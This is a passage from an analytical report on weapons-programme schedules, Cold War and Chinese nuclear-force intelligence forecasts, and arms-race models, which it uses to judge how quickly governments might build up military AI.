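The correction has held up well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2024) found that major programmes that had delivered an initial capability took 11 years on average, against the 8 originally planned. This is 1.375 times the planned time, near the bottom of the range that Marshall and Meckling gave 65 years earlier.

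The rule corrects the average error, but individual programmes still vary widely. With individual factors between 1.1 and 2.5, a promised 8 years would become anything from about 9 to 20. The rule also applies only to a programme's first estimate. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (Carson 2026), which summarises GAO's review from the previous year, reports that 24 of 30 unfinished programmes had already delayed IOC since their first full estimate. Multiplying their latest estimates by 1.5 would count part of the delay twice.

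New technology probably needs a larger correction. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to sort the 22 systems by how big an advance each one attempted. They could test this best on costs, for which they had more data, and two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and changes in the number ordered:

| Technical advance | Latest cost estimate as a multiple of the earliest |
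|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Medium | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Large | 3.4 to 5.0 |
| All 22 systems | 2.4 to 3.2 |

For all 22 systems, costs therefore rose by 140 to 220%. Marshall and Meckling's summary gives increases of 200 to 300%, apparently because they counted a tripled cost as a 300% increase. They reported that predictions of dates, too, became less accurate as projects became more ambitious, but gave no separate figures. Harman's *Acquisition Cost Experience and Predictability* (RAND, 1971) found somewhat less cost bias in the 1960s than in the 1950s, but hardly any change in the process as a whole.

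Marshall and Meckling thought incentives easily explained the optimism. Contractors wanted the military to accept their proposals, the military wanted approval from the Defense Department and Congress, and nobody faced much of a penalty for overpromising. When a project ran into trouble, the services usually insisted on the performance they had asked for and accepted a later delivery date. In 2026, the GAO described similar incentives. Officials have to secure money years ahead, before they know whether a design will work, and they try to spend it quickly so they don't lose it to another programme.

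Tate proposes measuring a schedule's optimism by subtracting the planned time from the average for weapons of the same type and dividing by that average. A 6-year plan where the average is 8 years scores (8 − 6) ÷ 8 = 25%. Programmes with higher scores slipped more, and by a larger percentage than their score. Tate suspects that excessive optimism either indicates a deeper problem or causes further delays. But part of the gap arises because slippage is a percentage of the plan, while optimism is a percentage of the average. A 6-year plan that takes the average 8 years slips by 33%. Tate's result is still a good reason to start a forecast from the average for similar weapons and then adjust it for the official schedule.

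### Whether programmes have become slower

GAO's average for the expected length of unfinished major programmes rose from over 10 years in 2024 to almost 12 in 2025 and over 12 in 2026. This rise overstates any slowdown, because the list of programmes changes each year and the later figures include the time that some of them had spent on the middle tier.

Studies of longer periods disagree about whether programmes are taking longer. *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, RAND, 1990) found that development times varied widely within each decade but concluded that they had apparently lengthened. Tate looked at about 100 programmes and parts of programmes and found no trend since the late 1980s, with the median staying at about eight years. *Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform* (Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues, Center for Strategic and International Studies,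 2020) found no significant trend among 237 completed programmes going back to 1962.

| Source | Programmes | Time to IOC |
|---|---|---|
| Tate | About 100, since the late 1980s | Median about 8 years |
| Dwyer and colleagues | 52 completed fixed-wing aircraft, since 1962 | Average 6.3 years |
| Dwyer and colleagues | 17 completed helicopters, since 1962 | Average 7.7 years |
| GAO | 43 major programmes past IOC, in the 2026 review | Average 11 years |
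| GAO | 17 unfinished major programmes, in the 2026 review | Planned average 12.4 years |

The older studies and GAO get different figures partly because they measure from different points. Tate, and Dwyer and colleagues, mostly measure from the Pentagon's approval of full development, which can come years after work on the idea began. GAO starts earlier for some programmes, including those that began on the middle tier. A few very long programmes also raise an average more than a median. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, needed about 21 years. A reasonable starting estimate of the time from approval to first use is eight years for a typical large American weapon and eleven or twelve for the largest current ones.

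Reformers have tried to shorten delivery times since the 1960s. Dwyer and colleagues divide these efforts into seven cycles that gave more control either to the defense secretary's office or to the services and their contractors. In 1969, for example, the Pentagon set up a council to review each program at three milestones. The Reagan administration later cut the number of reviews, and in the 1990s officials cut the procurement workforce by nearly half and let contractors follow commercial standards. In 2016, Congress moved control back to the services to speed up procurement.

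Average cycle times hardly differed between these periods. Programmes that began under tighter central control were slightly quicker, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). They also slipped less from their original schedules. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only narrowly, and the study tested several relationships, which makes a chance result more likely. Central control may have made schedules more realistic without speeding up delivery. Dwyer and colleagues include unfinished programmes at their planned durations and leave out cancelled ones, so their data probably understate the delays.

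The latest attempt at reform is the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which the Pentagon issued in November 2025. The Pentagon plans to manage related weapons together as portfolios, adapt testing to the size of each programme and track the maturity of technologies in middle-tier programmes more closely. It also proposes exploring a new route that could use commercial products to deliver combinations of sensors and weapons within 24 months of a request. Most of the dates in GAO's July 2026 report were gathered before the strategy appeared, so they can't show whether it works. Even by late 2026, a programme begun under it would be only about a year old. Past reforms give little reason to expect a large effect, but few of them relied so heavily on buying existing products.

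Dwyer and colleagues suspect that reforms change little because the technology sets the pace. Tate gives evidence for this from NASA's space probes. Bearden, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, scored each probe's complexity, c, from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to development times:

months = 20.1 × e^(1.72c).

The simplest probe would take about 20 months to build, one of middling complexity 47, and the most complex 112. Complexity accounted for about 72% of the variation in build time. Nearly all the probes that failed wholly or partly were ones NASA had tried to build in less time than expected for their complexity.

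Technical difficulty can delay a weapon, as can bureaucratic inertia. If a weapon takes ten years because its parts are hard to make work together, a government with perfect routines would also need a long time. Cycle times don't separate these causes. They also start only once a programme officially exists, so they miss the years in which an organization resists or ignores an idea, when inertia may cause most of its delay.

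AI might shorten the technical part of the delay. In a summary of Tate's work, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2016) suggested that software might now limit the speed of complex programmes, and that only asking for less software or developing it differently would help. AI that writes and tests software well could therefore remove some of the delay. It would do less to speed up flight tests, shipbuilding and crew training, and the Pentagon's records don't show how many of the eight years each of these takes.

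### China and Europe

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Dwyer and colleagues found little public data on Chinese programs, so they compared their American averages with a handful of Chinese systems. China took about 16 years to field the J-20 stealth fighter and 11 for the Y-20 transport plane, compared with the American average of 6.3 years for aircraft. A Chinese attack submarine and a destroyer took about nine years each, and the aircraft carrier *Shandong* took six. The American average for ships and submarines was 6.8 years.

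These few cases don't support the idea that an authoritarian government automatically builds weapons faster, and they give little support to the opposite idea. The Chinese systems are individual examples, and analysts inferred their start dates from public reports, which may date a project from its first studies. A new Chinese fighter is also more comparable to the F-22 than to the average of 52 American aircraft since 1962, many of which were less ambitious.

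European programmes have also run late. A group of European governments ordered the A400M transport plane in 2003 and expected deliveries to begin in 2009, but France received the first one in 2013. Britain's National Audit Office published yearly reports on delays to major defence projects for many years. Those reports would be a better comparison with GAO's figures than one well-known aircraft.

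### The fast programmes

Governments have sometimes fielded important weapons much faster than these averages. The usual American examples are the Atlas intercontinental missile, the Polaris submarine missile and the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq in 2007.

| Programme | Start | First fielding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Air Force gives it top priority, May 1954 | First missile on alert, October 1959 | About 5½ years |
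| Polaris | Pentagon approves the missile, December 1956 | First submarine patrol, November 1960 | About 4 years |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | First large contracts, January 2007 | About 1,500 in Iraq, December 2007 | About 11 months |

Each of these programs looks slower when measured from an earlier starting point because, as with the atomic bomb, much of the delay came before leaders decided to hurry. In January 1951, almost nine years before the first Atlas missile went on alert, the Air Force hired Convair to work on what became Atlas. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq asked for more than a thousand mine-resistant vehicles because roadside bombs were killing troops in vehicles that offered little protection from below. Their request stalled in the Marine Corps bureaucracy. In May 2007 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, made the vehicles the Pentagon's highest procurement priority,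 and production then rose quickly.

All three programmes had plenty of money and high-level support. They also gave up some performance to save time, which the programmes that Marshall and Meckling studied seldom did. In 1954 an advisory committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement for Atlas, because new, lighter hydrogen bombs could destroy a target without landing so close to it. The Navy accepted a shorter range for the first Polaris and built its first missile submarine by inserting a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction. The mine-resistant vehicles used designs that manufacturers had already largely developed, and drew on South African experience from the 1970s. Many proved too heavy for Afghan roads, and in 2009 the Pentagon ordered a lighter model.

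In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky attributed much of the Polaris programme's success to its managers' skill at keeping other officials from interfering. He thought their computerized planning system did more to impress outsiders than to run the project. His account fits organizational process theory fairly well, since the Navy had set up a special office outside its ordinary bureaus and did not have to persuade those bureaus to change first. It also suggests why the speed is hard to copy, since a special office and first claim on suppliers would give no programme priority if every programme had them.

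These cases are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a crash programme works. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber that they never built. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, are a more recent example. The Pentagon made them a top priority in 2018, partly in response to Russian and Chinese work, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep the programmes on schedule. By the time of GAO's 2026 review, a Navy programme for an air-launched version had ended without delivering a weapon, and two others had each fallen at least a year behind in moving to the next stage. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* reports that production problems had also delayed the Army's second hypersonic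 battery to fiscal 2028.

A fast programme can reach initial operational capability (IOC) before its weapon is reliable. Engineers later found a defect in the first Polaris warheads that would probably have made many of them fail. The submarines may still have deterred the Soviet Union, which didn't know about the defect. But a forecaster who assumed that IOC meant a working weapon would have overestimated the American force of the early 1960s.

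Drezner and Smith's evidence is less selective than a list of famous successes. They found no strong link between a programme's planned length and how well it kept to schedule, so a short plan need not make a programme late. Ordinary aircraft and ships took between six and seven years on average, which makes Atlas and Polaris look less exceptional. Top priority seems to have saved these two programmes a few years each. Only the mine-resistant vehicles arrived within months, and their manufacturers had already done most of the development.

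A government's response to AI could resemble either kind of programme. If the Pentagon bought an existing model and gave it to staff who already work on computers, the mine-resistant vehicles would be a fair precedent, and many users could have it within a year of a firm decision. Adapting a commercial product for combat can still fail, as the Army's headset shows. Designing new aircraft, submarines or missiles around AI would be more like Polaris. If the government started a crash programme in 2027 and it went as well as Polaris did, the first units would be ready in about 2031. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI is deployed throughout the armed forces three years earlier.

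## Intelligence estimates compared with what rivals built

Governments also have to forecast how fast their rivals will move, usually without seeing the rivals' budgets or schedules. AI forecasters face a similar problem, because predicting an American-Chinese arms race requires guessing how quickly the other side will act. The United States has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts, and historians have checked some of them against what the Soviet Union built. The most famous failure is the missile gap, the belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States.

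### The missile gap as a scored forecast

The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a committee appointed by President Eisenhower delivered the Gaither Report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on their bases. Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, said in the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the committee expected the danger to be greatest in 1961.

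The official forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed written judgments of the US intelligence agencies. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed them in a November 1968 paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The State Department's Office of the Historian has published part of the August 1958 estimate in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave the forecast for mid-1960 in a short memoir, the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

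The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960 and that only two were in place by the end of that year. Kaplan, speaking from memory, put the number in 1961 at four, and historians commonly give the same figure.

| Date of estimate | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | First ICBMs operational between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 500 possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | First on duty January 1960; four in 1961 |
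| August 1958 | First ten during 1959; 100 possible in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | Two at the end of 1960; four in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960; 140 to 200 launchers probable in mid-1961 | No more than two in mid-1960; four in 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already operational | About four |

A simple score for such forecasts is the estimated number divided by the actual one. A result above 1 means that the forecaster expected the rival to build more than it did. The February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 scores between

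140 ÷ 4 = 35 and 200 ÷ 4 = 50.

The September 1961 estimate still scores between 2.5 and 6, even though it described the present. The December 1957 figure would score 125, but that comparison is less fair because the figure was offered as a possibility. Published accounts also disagree about the 1957 figure. The Strategy Bridge gives 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961, double the number in the CIA's review.

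The agencies' dates for the first missiles were much more accurate. In December 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to reach initial operational capability (IOC) about six to eighteen months before it did. In August 1958 they expected it during 1959, and the first missile went on duty within weeks of the end of that year. But the Soviet Union didn't have 500 ICBMs until about 1967, about six years after the date the agencies had thought possible, so an evaluator who looked only at IOC would have rated the forecasts too highly.

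Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, explained in a briefing note he drafted in February 1961 that the agencies were fairly sure about the Soviet missile's development and performance because American monitors could detect nearly every successful test. They had only fragments of evidence about its production and deployment. Kent wrote that "we would prefer to pass over it completely," but the threat was too important to give no numbers. The historian John Prados made a similar distinction at the JFK Library. He said that anyone can count the cars running on Boston's subway today, but nobody can know what its managers will decide about replacing them ten years from now.

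### The bomber gap

Before the missile gap, American estimators made a similar but smaller error about Soviet bombers. In 1955, according to The Strategy Bridge, they expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It had between 100 and 200, so the forecast was four to eight times too high. The estimators had relied partly on the floor area of Soviet aircraft factories and on a count of the bombers at a 1955 air show near Moscow. The historian Tim Naftali told the same JFK Library audience that the Soviets had repeatedly flown the same planes past the foreign observers.

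The CIA's economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be producing so many bombers. By that time, Kaplan said, the forecast for 1961 was 500 bombers. When the Soviet Union tested its ICBM, analysts concluded that it had given up the bombers to build missiles, and they expected 500 of those too. They had corrected the bomber forecast but still believed that the Soviet Union was preparing a large intercontinental force.

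### Why the estimates were so high

Stoertz put most of the blame on missing evidence. Soviet security was tight, the country was too large for American spy planes to cover, and the United States had little experience of its own with missiles. Estimators therefore decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show that there was none. That was reasonable, but it justifies a wide range of numbers, including very low ones. It does not explain why the lowest probable figure for mid-1961 was 140.

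British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar and perhaps the same raw material, so the evidence allowed a better forecast than the American one. For most of the period, however, the British did rather badly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, so they were not better analysts in general. The two countries' analysts started from different assumptions, which largely determined their estimates because there was so little evidence.

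Many readers also took "could" to mean "will". In August 1958 the agencies estimated how fast Soviet industry could produce missiles and launch sites and train crews. They warned in footnotes that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily, to give some measure of capacity, and were not estimating what the Soviet Union would probably build. Politicians and journalists then compared such figures with the number of missiles the United States planned to have. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a product of this comparison. It was only in January 1960 that the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress the estimate now covered what the Soviet Union would probably do.

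Even after that change, the estimate of February 1960, which was explicitly about probable numbers, was still 35 to 50 times too high. Confusion between possible and probable numbers therefore explains much of the public alarm after 1957, but not the estimators' own error.

The same confusion returned in 1998, when a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, assessed the missile threat from countries such as North Korea and Iran. It concluded that these two could threaten the United States with ICBMs within about five years of deciding to do so. North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, so as a forecast that it would have one by 2003, the warning was at least fourteen years too early. But the commission counted the five years from a decision whose date it did not predict, so its members could defend the warning whatever happened. The 1999 NIE did separate likely from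 possible developments, but the Arms Control Association objects that it led with the possible ones, including an Iranian ICBM test between 2005 and 2010. Iran launched a small satellite in 2009 but did not test an ICBM in those years.

The Air Force also had an interest in high estimates, because it wanted more bombers and missiles and a large Soviet force was the best argument for buying them. Its representatives often dissented from the missile estimates as too low, while the Army's often dissented from them as too high. The Air Force's interest can explain why its figures were the highest, but the other agencies also accepted figures that were far too high, and the CIA had no similar budget at stake. Electoral interests explain even less of the original error, since the first estimates came almost three years before the 1960 election, but they do explain why the idea of a missile gap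 spread. Senator John F. Kennedy made the gap a campaign issue, and as president he joked on a secret recording that he had helped spread the myth.

The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. A US Army officer with access to the intelligence estimates was also spying for him, which gave him an unusual advantage. Such bluffing makes a government look faster than it is. Forecasters should expect it from a country that is behind and from any company or ministry that wants to seem ahead.

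Estimators who lacked evidence about Soviet industry often based their estimates on American industry. The Strategy Bridge, drawing on the historian Lawrence Freedman, reports that they assumed the Soviet Union could increase production to 500 missiles a year because they thought American factories could. According to Naftali, however, Soviet leaders in those years were discussing how many floors apartment blocks should have and worrying that balconies would collapse under people watching a parade, as recorded in leadership documents.

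The most damaging assumption was about Soviet motives. According to Stoertz, the estimators considered how many American targets the Soviet Union would want to threaten, and concluded that a large force ready in 1961 would give it a great but brief advantage. They then predicted something close to that force. This reasoning follows the rational policy model that Allison criticized.

The estimators were also slow to change their minds. In April 1960, a group from several agencies reported that it could confirm only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam. Its chairman briefed the head of the CIA, who set up a permanent group to look further. The published estimate stayed much the same until the presidential election in November, and the agencies did not make their large correction until mid-1961. By then they had better evidence, including satellite photographs. But Kaplan also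 described a reluctance to believe the low numbers. Hardly anyone in the agencies was ready to give up the idea that the Soviet Union was planning a surprise attack, which it could not be doing with only a dozen missiles.

### A slow bureaucracy or a deliberate choice

An AI sceptic might cite the missile gap as a case of forecasters neglecting bureaucratic inertia. The Soviet Union had a working missile in 1957 and strong reasons to deploy it, but had almost none in service four years later. Allison largely blamed the Soviet Ground Forces (the army), which controlled the missiles until 1960. The NSA analyst's memoir gives this some support. Early in 1960, after the Soviet Union had announced a separate missile service, there were still signs that some strategic missile units answered to the Ground Forces.

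Stoertz gave a different explanation. By September 1961, US intelligence had concluded that sometime in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few first-generation ICBMs and concentrate on the next generation. They had good reason to wait, because the first missile was enormous, took many hours to prepare for launch and stood on an exposed pad. Naftali, using Soviet records, described a related decision in late 1959, when he said the Soviets were "making a decision to be behind". Khrushchev thought the military was costing too much, so he decided to cut conventional forces and put money into strategic missiles that would not be ready for several more years.

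If organizational drag was the main cause, Soviet leaders should have ordered a large first-generation force and received a small one. If they chose to wait, they should have ordered a small force from the start. The CIA's conclusion favours the second explanation, but it was an American inference made three years after the event, not a Soviet document.

Choice and drag may also have worked together. The Soviet Union deployed hundreds of shorter-range missiles against Europe in these years, which both an army that controlled the missiles and leaders who remembered the German invasion of 1941 would have wanted. The timing of the later growth is also ambiguous. The number of ICBMs began to rise in 1962, after the new service had displaced the Ground Forces, but that was also when the second generation became available. Technical trouble had also delayed the second generation. In October 1960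 one of the new missiles exploded on its launch pad and killed the new service's commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, and dozens of others.

If bureaucratic inertia was responsible, it would make sense to add several years to most forecasts of what a rival will field. If leaders instead chose to wait, a forecaster should ask whether the current version of the weapon is worth buying in quantity. Governments face this choice with any fast-improving technology, because a large order today may soon be obsolete. A government that waits will look slow even if its organizations could have moved quickly, and it may then buy a great deal at once. On the present evidence, the missile gap shows the danger of assuming that a rival will build everything it can, but it is only moderate evidence that bureaucratic inertia held the rival back.

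### Rivals who moved faster than expected

American forecasters had made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb. From 1948 the CIA held that the Soviet Union could not finish one before mid-1950 and would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, almost a year before the earliest date the agency had thought possible. On the measure used for weapons programmes, the error in the mid-1953 estimate was about −4 years. A CIA memorandum of 20 September 1949 still gave the old dates.

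Other Americans had made better and worse guesses. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who oversaw American war research, wrote that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty years. He believed the Soviets lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it. He also didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from his laboratories, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design.

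Inertia did little to slow the Soviet bomb project. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, who had long run the secret police. Like the Navy's special office for Polaris, the committee stood outside the ordinary bureaucracy, though Beria could also use prison labour and the fear of punishment. The project tested its first bomb four years later. A test comes before initial operational capability (IOC), however, and the Soviet air force did not drop an atomic bomb until October 1951.

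A longer run of forecasts in the 1960s was too low. In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 predictions of Soviet bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles with the numbers later deployed. The predictions came from the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two cases, and in 42 the Soviet Union deployed at least as many weapons as the top of the range.

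This is better evidence than a single famous failure, because Wohlstetter scored a series of forecasts by the same office. But the 51 predictions are not independent. If the defense secretary forecast the 1968 Soviet force in 1964, 1965 and 1966, one unexpected surge in construction would make all three forecasts too low. Critics also objected that Wohlstetter had started his count just after the missile gap and left out defensive weapons. In the mid-1960s many American officials expected the Soviet Union to build a nationwide missile defense, but it built one only around Moscow, with 64 interceptors.

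Satellites may have contributed to the low forecasts. After 1961 analysts could see silos under construction and predict fairly well what would be ready in a year or two. Beyond that, they had to guess how many more silos the Soviet Union would start, and after the embarrassment of overestimating Soviet missiles during the missile gap, they had reason to guess low. A 1989 CIA review found that the main estimates from 1974 to 1986 had instead overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces.

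### China's warheads

Forecasts of China's nuclear force are more recent, and some are for dates that have not yet arrived. They are also harder to score, because China has never published the size of its arsenal, so they can only be compared with other estimates. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the stockpile at about 620 warheads, but that figure depends on the assumption that China has made a significant number of warheads for missiles it is still fielding. They also warn that analysts can end up repeating one another's numbers.

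The early American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, projected that China would have as many as 818 nuclear warheads by 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*. In 1999 the agency estimated that China had 140 to 157, less than a fifth of that projection, and forecast 358 to 464 for 2020. The Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s, roughly half the 1999 forecast.

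The Pentagon's next forecast was too low. Its 2020 report projected that the stockpile would at least double over the next decade, as new missiles entered service. Within a year, independent researchers had found large fields of new missile silos in satellite photographs. The forecasts and counts then rose together:

| Pentagon report | Estimated warheads at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
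| 2021 | | Up to 700 by 2027; 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 |
| December 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 |

China had more than 500 operational warheads in May 2023 by the Pentagon's count, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*. On these figures, the stockpile doubled in under three years, at least seven years sooner than the Pentagon had forecast. The forecast was for "at least" a doubling, so it was not strictly wrong, but anyone who planned around a doubling by 2030 would have been unprepared.

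The size of the error depends on the starting figure. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, gives about 290 warheads for 2019 and 620 now. If growth was steady in percentage terms, the stockpile doubled in

7 × ln 2 ÷ ln(620 ÷ 290) ≈ 6.4 years.

That is still clearly faster than ten, but about half the apparent error disappears. Some of the difference between the Pentagon's 2020 and 2023 figures may therefore reflect better counting or different rules about which warheads to count.

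The 2021 forecast looks good so far. A straight line from 220 warheads in 2020 to 700 in 2027 passes through about 630 in 2026, almost exactly the current estimate. The forecast for 2030 is less secure. An official who presented the 2024 report described the growth as consistent with the previous three years, according to Kuramitsu (2025), in *Pentagon Says Chinese Nuclear Arsenal Still Growing*. A year later the Pentagon reported that production had slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives the earlier pace as about 100 warheads a year. To get from 620 in mid-2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030, China would have to add

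(1,000 − 620) ÷ 4.5 ≈ 84 a year,

so production would have to return to nearly its old pace.

The Pentagon still kept its forecast for 2030. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how production can be slowing during what the Pentagon's report calls a massive expansion. Both are possible if the slowdown is brief, or if China is still fielding missiles for warheads it has already made. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extrapolated from growth between 2019 and 2023 to get both its 2030 forecast and its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035. The Pentagon has omitted the 2035 figure from its reports since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues write that China could probably reach about 1,000 warheads with the material it already had in 2023, but would have to produce more for another 1,000 by 2035.

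The 2020 forecasters expected a small force to grow moderately, while the 2022 forecasters expected a recent burst of growth to continue for thirteen years. Both groups assumed that the future would resemble the recent past, but they held different things constant, which Allison's rule allows.

Zhang argues from Chinese sources that the leadership came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. China began building some 320 silos in the desert in 2020. The warhead designs were ready before it stopped testing in 1996, which removed one source of delay. On this account, China took about four or five years to recognize the threat and decide on a larger force, and about as long again to begin the most visible part of it. This suggests that the Pentagon made its 2020 forecast after the decision but before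 there was evidence of it. Some American officials dispute Zhang's interpretation and believe China wants parity or a force for coercion, but the dates matter more here than the motive.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

In these forecasts, governments were sometimes slower than their rivals expected and sometimes faster. American forecasters overestimated Soviet bomber and missile production in the 1950s, Soviet modernization after 1974, and China's buildup in 1984 and 1999. They underestimated the Soviet bomb project, Soviet missile construction in the 1960s, and China's buildup in 2020. The missile gap, an overestimate, is by far the largest error and would dominate any average. But the most systematic collection, Wohlstetter's 51 predictions, shows a tendency to underestimate.

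A tempting alternative is that forecasters overreact to their last surprise. The Soviet bomb came early, so they expected too many bombers and missiles. They found almost no missiles in 1961, so they expected too few for the rest of the decade. After Wohlstetter and others had criticized the low forecasts, the next ones were too high. The people involved did describe some of this at the time, and it is probably part of the truth. The pattern itself is weak evidence, however. The Soviet record described here has five episodes: the bomb (too low), the bombers (too high), the missile gap (too high), the 1960s (too low) and the years from 1974 to 1986 (too high). The direction changed three times out of a possible four. If each error were as likely to go one way as the other, at least three changes would happen by chance with probability

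(4 + 1) ÷ 16 ≈ 31%.

China fits the pattern less well, because the 1984 and 1999 forecasts were both too high, and the corrected forecast made after the surprise of 2020 has so far been accurate.

Adding several years to every forecast would have improved those of 1957 and 1984 but made those of 1948, 1965 and 2020 less accurate. Even the fast cases took years, though, counting from the leaders' decision. The Soviet bomb took four years, and the Soviet Union needed about seven after the Cuban missile crisis to overtake the United States in land-based missiles. China began its silo fields four or five years after setting the size of its new force. These periods are similar to the usual delivery times of large American weapons, or somewhat shorter. American analysts were surprised largely because they did not know that a rival had already decided to build.

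AI forecasters likewise have to estimate both when, if ever, Chinese or American leaders will commit to a crash programme and how long the programme will then take to deliver. Weapons records are a fair guide only to the delivery time. Leaders may also keep the decision secret, so a lack of visible activity in late 2026 is only weak evidence that neither government will have a large military AI programme by 2030.

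## Statistical studies of arms races and military budgets

Most governments publish a military budget every year, so researchers can check whether a country's spending follows its rival's spending or its own previous budget more closely. Forecasters have good reason to expect arms races if the rival's spending matters more, but the objection from inertia gains support if the previous budget does.

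### Richardson's equations

Most of these studies start from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the two equations. If x and y are the arms of two countries,

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

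The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country adds arms. The term ky is its reaction to the rival, which increases with the rival's arms. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows growth as the country's own force becomes larger and more expensive. The constant g is a standing grievance that would lead the country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the rival's equivalents of k, a and g.

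Suppose the two countries are identical, with k = 0.1, a = 0.2 and g = 10. Each will settle at 10 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) = 100 units of arms. If k rises to 0.3, the reaction (k) exceeds the brake (a) and arms grow without limit, eventually by about 10% a year, which doubles them every seven years. For arms to double every two years, the reaction would have to be much stronger than the brake, with k exceeding a by about 0.35. In general, arms grow without limit when kl is greater than ab.

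These equations assume that each country reacts immediately. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) credits Hill with probably the first version that includes a time lag. In the runaway example, a five-year lag cuts the growth rate from 10% to about 4% a year, so arms still grow without limit but double every 16 years instead of every seven.

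Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because each country's arms industry and armed forces keep pushing for more, or because both countries fear a third. The number a, which restrains spending in the model, is also ambiguous. As Smith points out, it could measure fatigue, how quickly a government moves towards the force it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

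### Last year's budget or the rival's arms

In *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy* (1975), the political scientist Hans Rattinger tried to separate inertia from reaction in the military spending of the European members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact from 1950 onwards. He found that bureaucratic momentum influenced their spending much more than either the other alliance's spending or the level of tension in Europe did.

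A companion study in German, *Rüstung in Europa*, explains the method. It first predicts each alliance's spending from its spending the year before, then checks whether the errors in that prediction followed the other alliance's stock of arms, measured by adding up its past spending. If the alliances were reacting to each other, the Warsaw Pact should have spent more than its trend in the year after NATO armed faster than its own.

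| | European NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in spending explained by last year's spending | 92% | 94% |
| Additional variation explained by the rival's arms | 0.3 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Variation in percentage deviations from the expected budget explained by the rival's arms | 36% | 10% |

The last row gives the action-reaction model more support. The Warsaw Pact's arms explained about a third of the variation in how far European NATO's spending departed from its expected budget, and a result this strong would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.002). The corresponding figure for the Warsaw Pact was 10%, which could more easily be chance (p = 0.075). Rattinger concluded that budgets had strong momentum and reacted fairly weakly to the other side.

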